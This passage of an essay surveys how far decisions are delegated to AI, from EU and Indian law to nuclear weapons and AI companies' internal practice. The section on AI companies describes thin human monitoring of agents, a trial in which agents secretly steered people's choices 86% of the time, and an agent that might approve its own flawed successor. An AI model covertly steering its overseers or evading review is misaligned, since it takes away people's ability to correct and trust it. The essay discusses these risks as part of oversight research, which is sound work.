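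States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order to attack a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent.

Cultures have depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and keep people company could spread harmful ideas without that limit.

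Some remedies might make things worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

Much depends on how far people's influence comes from being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies support them generously, in part because they vote. Norway grew rich from oil and stayed a democracy. Neither example fully matches the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, since working voters expect to retire one day and Norwegians still do most of Norway's work. But both suggest that votes and established institutions can protect people who are less needed than before.

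Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out resistance. Jedlička's examples are the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Countries also have very different institutions, so Jedlička doubts that they would all decline together and thinks open conflict is more likely than a quiet decline. The criticism is fair, but the examples partly support the original argument. The textile workers failed to stop the machines, and the writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed them.

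### Many people with the same adviser

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about whole populations consulting a few similar models. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one good applicant in 100,000 will be rejected by all five. If they all use the same program, and it also wrongly rejects one in ten, that whole tenth will be rejected by all five. A program more accurate than each employer was before would still make all five reject the same people.

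They also describe a feedback loop in which developers train models on what people write, while people increasingly write and choose under the influence of models. Filtering out AI-written text would not restore an independent record of human judgement, because people who had taken a model's advice would have written much of the rest.

Nobody knows how far this has gone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno count something as delegation only if a person acts on a model's answer in an important matter with little checking or thought of their own. Most studies ask people whether they use AI for advice, or would, and do not observe what they decide. The study of Claude conversations did not observe this either. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI can give people more choices, particularly those who could never afford a lawyer or financial adviser. They expect decisions to be most uniform where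 a few companies supply the models, the models give similar advice and people have nobody else to ask.

### Lost skills and withdrawn systems

Earlier tools removed skills that few people miss. Hardly any engineers can still use a slide rule, and bridges have not become worse as a result. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves people to work out what to calculate, while AI can increasingly do both. Even so, a skill may not be worth keeping if the computer is better and always available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection rates for doctors at every skill level. How well a doctor does with AI matters more to her patient than how well she does without it. Her unaided skill still matters when the program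 breaks down, or when somebody has to notice that it is wrong.

People can also recover a lost skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The academy could resume teaching it because textbooks and people who knew the method still existed.

Institutions have taken decisions back from computers too. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades after the pandemic forced exams to be cancelled, and dropped the results within days when pupils protested. Poland scrapped its program for sorting unemployed people in 2019, and Australia abandoned Robodebt. But these systems were all fairly new. Teachers in England had also already assessed every pupil, so the regulator could use their judgements instead. Weizenbaum worried about systems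 that have been in place for decades, whose owners have nothing to go back to.

### Evidence that would settle it

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across a society. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people, but they mostly show people using skills they already have and reveal little about whether beginners are acquiring them.

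A better test would randomly assign some benefits offices to use the computer and others to work without it for ten years. Every caseworker would assess a set of claims unaided each year, including some in which an important moral consideration was easy to miss. If trainees in the two groups did equally well, fears of deskilling would be largely unfounded. If experienced caseworkers kept their skill but trainees in the computerised offices fell behind, the damage would be mostly hidden until the experienced caseworkers retired. Researchers could then give those trainees several months of practice without the computer to see whether they caught up. To test Weizenbaum's claim, each computerised office could switch its computer off for a week every year and count how many claims it could still decide.

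Gradual disempowerment is much harder to test. Researchers could compare countries over time to see whether governments respond less to voters as less of their tax revenue comes from wages. A clear answer might take decades, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, by then people might have too little influence to act on it.

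## Where laws, armed forces and AI companies have drawn limits

Lawmakers began to limit what could be delegated to computers long before anyone could measure the effects. In 1978, two years after Weizenbaum's book, France barred courts from basing any ruling that assesses a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Legislatures, courts, armed forces and AI companies have since reserved other decisions for people. Most of these limits still allow people to use AI for advice, and some carry no penalty.

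### Article 22 and the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would cover a computer's refusal of the injured worker's disability claim. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the people it harms can claim compensation.

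The European Commission explained why it wanted such a rule in 1992, while drafting an earlier version. It feared that a computer's result would have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that officials would give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibilities. The rule therefore rests on both the warning against uncritical trust and the view that somebody must answer for a decision. But a ban on decisions by computer alone does little to stop an official from giving a computer's advice too much weight.

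On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given someone a poor score, and a lender had then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If the court had ruled the other way, SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

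That April, a Dutch appeal court had similarly examined Uber's claim that its staff reviewed the computer's findings before the company dismissed drivers for fraud. The court found that the staff's part was little more than symbolic.

Germany also has a rule close to the distinction between calculation and judgement. Since 2017, its general administrative law has let an authority leave a ruling entirely to a computer if a law permits this and the authority has no discretion or room for assessment. A computer could therefore refuse a permit because the applicant is too young, but not because he seems unreliable. Under a looser rule for German welfare offices, a computer may decide a claim unless something about the case calls for an official. The rule does not specify who would notice that a case needs an official, which was also the difficulty in Meehl's broken-leg example.

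### Changes in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present article as a general ban with exceptions and says the Commission wants to move away from this. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would turn the ban into a permission with conditions. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi expects that computers would then routinely decide on jobs and credit, and that human intervention would be a formality. This is a campaign group's forecast, but the looser test of necessity would allow companies to automate more decisions.

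National governments seem less keen on the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that an early compromise text in the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to drop it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The existing Article 22 still applies, because the European Parliament has yet to settle its own position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it will probably do so in February 2027.

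Britain has replaced the ban with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now let a computer make most significant decisions alone, but it must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as medical records, so a British disability office would still need the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis. For most other decisions, the law is close to Moor's position, except that it requires human review only when the person asks for it.

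### Courts and arbitrators

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Its preamble states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", though a preamble is not binding by itself. The binding duties mostly concern design. Suppliers must build these systems so that people can oversee them, guard against relying too much on their output, and disregard it. Suppliers that fail to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27 according to Digital Policy Alert, postponed them to December 2027.

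The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, goes further. It would bar courts from reaching a judgment, order or finding through a computer alone. With official approval, courts could use AI to transcribe hearings, translate documents, find precedents and summarise files. If its output addresses what the ruling or sentence should be, the judge would have to treat it as advice and evaluate it independently.

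The draft also forbids some advice altogether. No court may use AI to score how likely someone is to flee or reoffend, or whether a witness is credible, even if a judge makes the final decision. This would rule out a program like the one Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York bail cases, so Indian judges would still have to predict who will flee, but without such help. Computers have done well at this task, so poor performance can't be the main justification for the ban. The draft cites "human primacy" and accountability, and a judge could not excuse a wrong decision by blaming the AI.

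The Chief Justice may relax most of the draft's other rules, but not these prohibitions. A breach triggers a report to an AI secretariat, and a committee of judges can then suspend the system. Anyone harmed by the breach can apply to the court that used the system. The draft sets no fixed penalty and does not automatically cancel the judgment. One weakness is that an officer may skip checking an AI's output for accuracy if he records his reasons in writing. A judge could therefore weigh a case independently but rely on a summary of the evidence that nobody had checked.

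The rules are not yet in force. In late November, the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft. Canada's Judicial Council already prohibits judges from delegating their decision-making authority to AI, according to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*.

Private arbitration allows AI a larger role, because both sides can agree to it. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, may change it and signs it. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (2025), by Kimo Gandall, Jack Kieffaber and Kenny McLaren, promotes Arbitrus, a service that goes further by letting a language model decide contract disputes itself. Consent answers much of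 Susienka's objection if both sides had a real choice, but much less of it if a company puts the arbitration clause in a contract that its customers never read. French law rules out services like Arbitrus for domestic disputes, because it requires the arbitrator to be a natural person.

### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Wiener warned in 1960 that people might let learning machines program the launch of nuclear missiles. According to both governments' written accounts, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. They did not state a reason, but the obvious one is that nobody can call back a nuclear strike.

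The statement provides for no inspections or penalties, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI may still be used to interpret radar signals and recommend a response. If an AI had been interpreting the signals from Thule in 1960 and, like the radar system's designers, had not accounted for the moon, a president could have kept full control of the launch and still acted on a false alarm.

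Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear launch, although being involved in a decision is less than controlling it. But no written statement released after the talks contained it, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so the narrower promise of 2024 remains firmer.

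Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Supporters of a ban argue that a machine cannot appreciate what it means to kill someone, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes. The governments' working group has drafted a text that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and require human judgement and control over the rest. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks, with Russia voting against. But the working group decides by consensus, so one country can block a text. Its mandate led up to a review conference in November 2026, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

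A US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the American military to a stricter limit than the directive does. Its terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department could still use Claude to analyse intelligence and help plan operations. The department wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use, and in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

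Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. He argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence. His limit on weapons therefore depended on how reliable AI was, and it could lapse as models improve, as could the more modest of Weizenbaum's bans.

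The department said it had no plans for either use, but it objected to a company deciding what the military may do within the law. The objection has some force, because voters can remove a government but have no say over Anthropic. But a supplier often knows better than its customer how its product fails, and companies are normally free to refuse a sale. Moor's rule doesn't help here, because both sides wanted people to choose and disagreed about which people.

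The government penalized Anthropic for keeping the limit. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

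OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The agreement barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control, so the limit depended on the government's own rules. If a company's refusal only sends the customer to another supplier, it does more to keep that company's conscience clear than to protect the public.

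### Decisions inside AI companies

AI companies also have to decide what to leave to their own models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these companies have handed AI research to AI agents. Agents now do most of the work, including writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its software. Agents also do most of the checking of that work. Anthropic's monitoring programs flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

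Decisions are the part of AI research that companies have delegated least to their models. People still set the general direction, and senior staff or safety committees still make what Pistillo and colleagues call go/no-go decisions, such as whether to begin an expensive training run or release a model. But the share of Anthropic's research and development that its model "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

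Outsiders can't tell which go/no-go decisions the companies have promised to keep for people. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval of "certain decisions", without naming them. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre to write a reporting standard under which companies would disclose:

- which decisions they reserve for people;
- how often their staff reject deliberately flawed proposals planted among the agents' real ones;
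- every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

The planted proposals address the worry that approval has become a formality. In 86% of cases in one trial the report cites, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. However, staff who suspect a test will read more carefully than usual, and a company could get a good score by planting obvious flaws, so somebody independent would have to write the proposals. Apollo Research, the group behind the report, already tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring programs and might gain work from such a rule, though this doesn't make the rule a bad idea.

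The standard would require companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, but it would not require them to reserve any, so a company could comply by publishing a very short list. The case for reserving decisions is partly that nobody can yet reliably tell whether an agent shares its developer's aims, and partly that some mistakes may be irreversible. An agent that approved its own successor could pass on its faults to a more capable model, which might then do the same. A person who approves each successor could prevent this, provided that she can recognise the faults.

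### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures already delegate decisions to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo suggests that governments and companies could borrow rules from American administrative law when they use AI to govern AI. Under that law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must say so very clearly if it wants the agency to decide a major question. Agencies must publish proposed rules, consider the public's comments and give their true reasons, so that a court can check how an agency decided even when the court can't judge the technical answer.

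For example, an AI might research how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to run further tests. It could follow clear instructions to propose a threshold, which an accountable person would accept or reject. Caputo thinks some matters should require human design or close human direction, perhaps including critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. Moor could give a similar answer about the fraud score.

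The comparison is useful but has weak points. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for lacking an intelligible principle only in 1935, so that rule has rarely stopped Congress from delegating. Courts can also question officials and read their records to check whether they gave their real reasons, but a language model's stated reasons are harder to check. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings will eventually give people a better view of an AI's reasons than they have of an agency's, but a rule that requires true reasons can't work properly until then.

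### The proposed Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He fears that AI could soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

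The compact does not yet specify any decisions that people must make, or any penalty. It might still help if it led governments to adopt disclosure rules like those Pistillo and colleagues propose, since countries can check a published list more easily than a promise to stay in control. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now the compact adds nothing that a British court could enforce.

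### Stakes, irreversibility and respect

The table compares the main limits. Some of them do not state their reasons, so the last column is partly an interpretation.

| Limit | Reserved for people | May AI advise? | On a breach | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Significant decisions, with exceptions | Yes, unless its advice in effect decides | Fines, compensation | Answering for decisions; uncritical trust |
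| Britain, 2025 act | Review on request; more for sensitive data | Yes, and it may often decide | Fines, compensation | Right to contest |
| EU AI Act, courts | The final ruling, in the preamble | Yes | Fines for suppliers, from December 2027 | Judicial independence |
| India's draft court rules | Rulings and sentences | Yes, but no risk scores | Suspension of the system, court orders | Human primacy; accountability |
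| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No penalty | Irreversibility |
| Anthropic's military terms | Selecting and attacking targets | Yes | Supplier may withdraw | Competence |
| AI companies' own practice | Go/no-go decisions, mostly unlisted | Yes | No fixed penalty | Irreversibility; uncritical trust |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Control of AI in general | Not settled | Not settled | Keeping humans in control |

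High stakes alone do not seem to explain where the limits fall, though this needs testing. In February 2025 the Court of Justice applied the EU's rules on automated decisions to a credit check that had led a phone company to refuse someone a contract worth €10 a month. Yet insulin pumps adjust doses while their wearers sleep, and pilots must obey a collision-avoidance computer when it contradicts a human controller, though a mistake by either device can kill. Respect for persons fits the rules for courts and offices better, since these mostly apply when somebody assesses a particular person. Irreversibility fits nuclear weapons and the release of AI models. But a mid-air collision is irreversible too, so whether a computer can be thoroughly tested beforehand probably matters as well. Speeding fines would be a good further test. Many countries let cameras and computers issue them, which suggests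 that lawmakers worry less about machines that measure what a driver did than about machines that assess what sort of person he is.

The other finding to test is that most limits require a human signature but still let the computer shape the decision. India's ban on risk scores is the clearest exception in the table, and Illinois's ban on AI therapy, which is not in the table, is another. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings show that courts can check how much the human signer actually decided, but they did so only after somebody sued. A regulator could check sooner by requiring each office to test its reviewers and publish the results.
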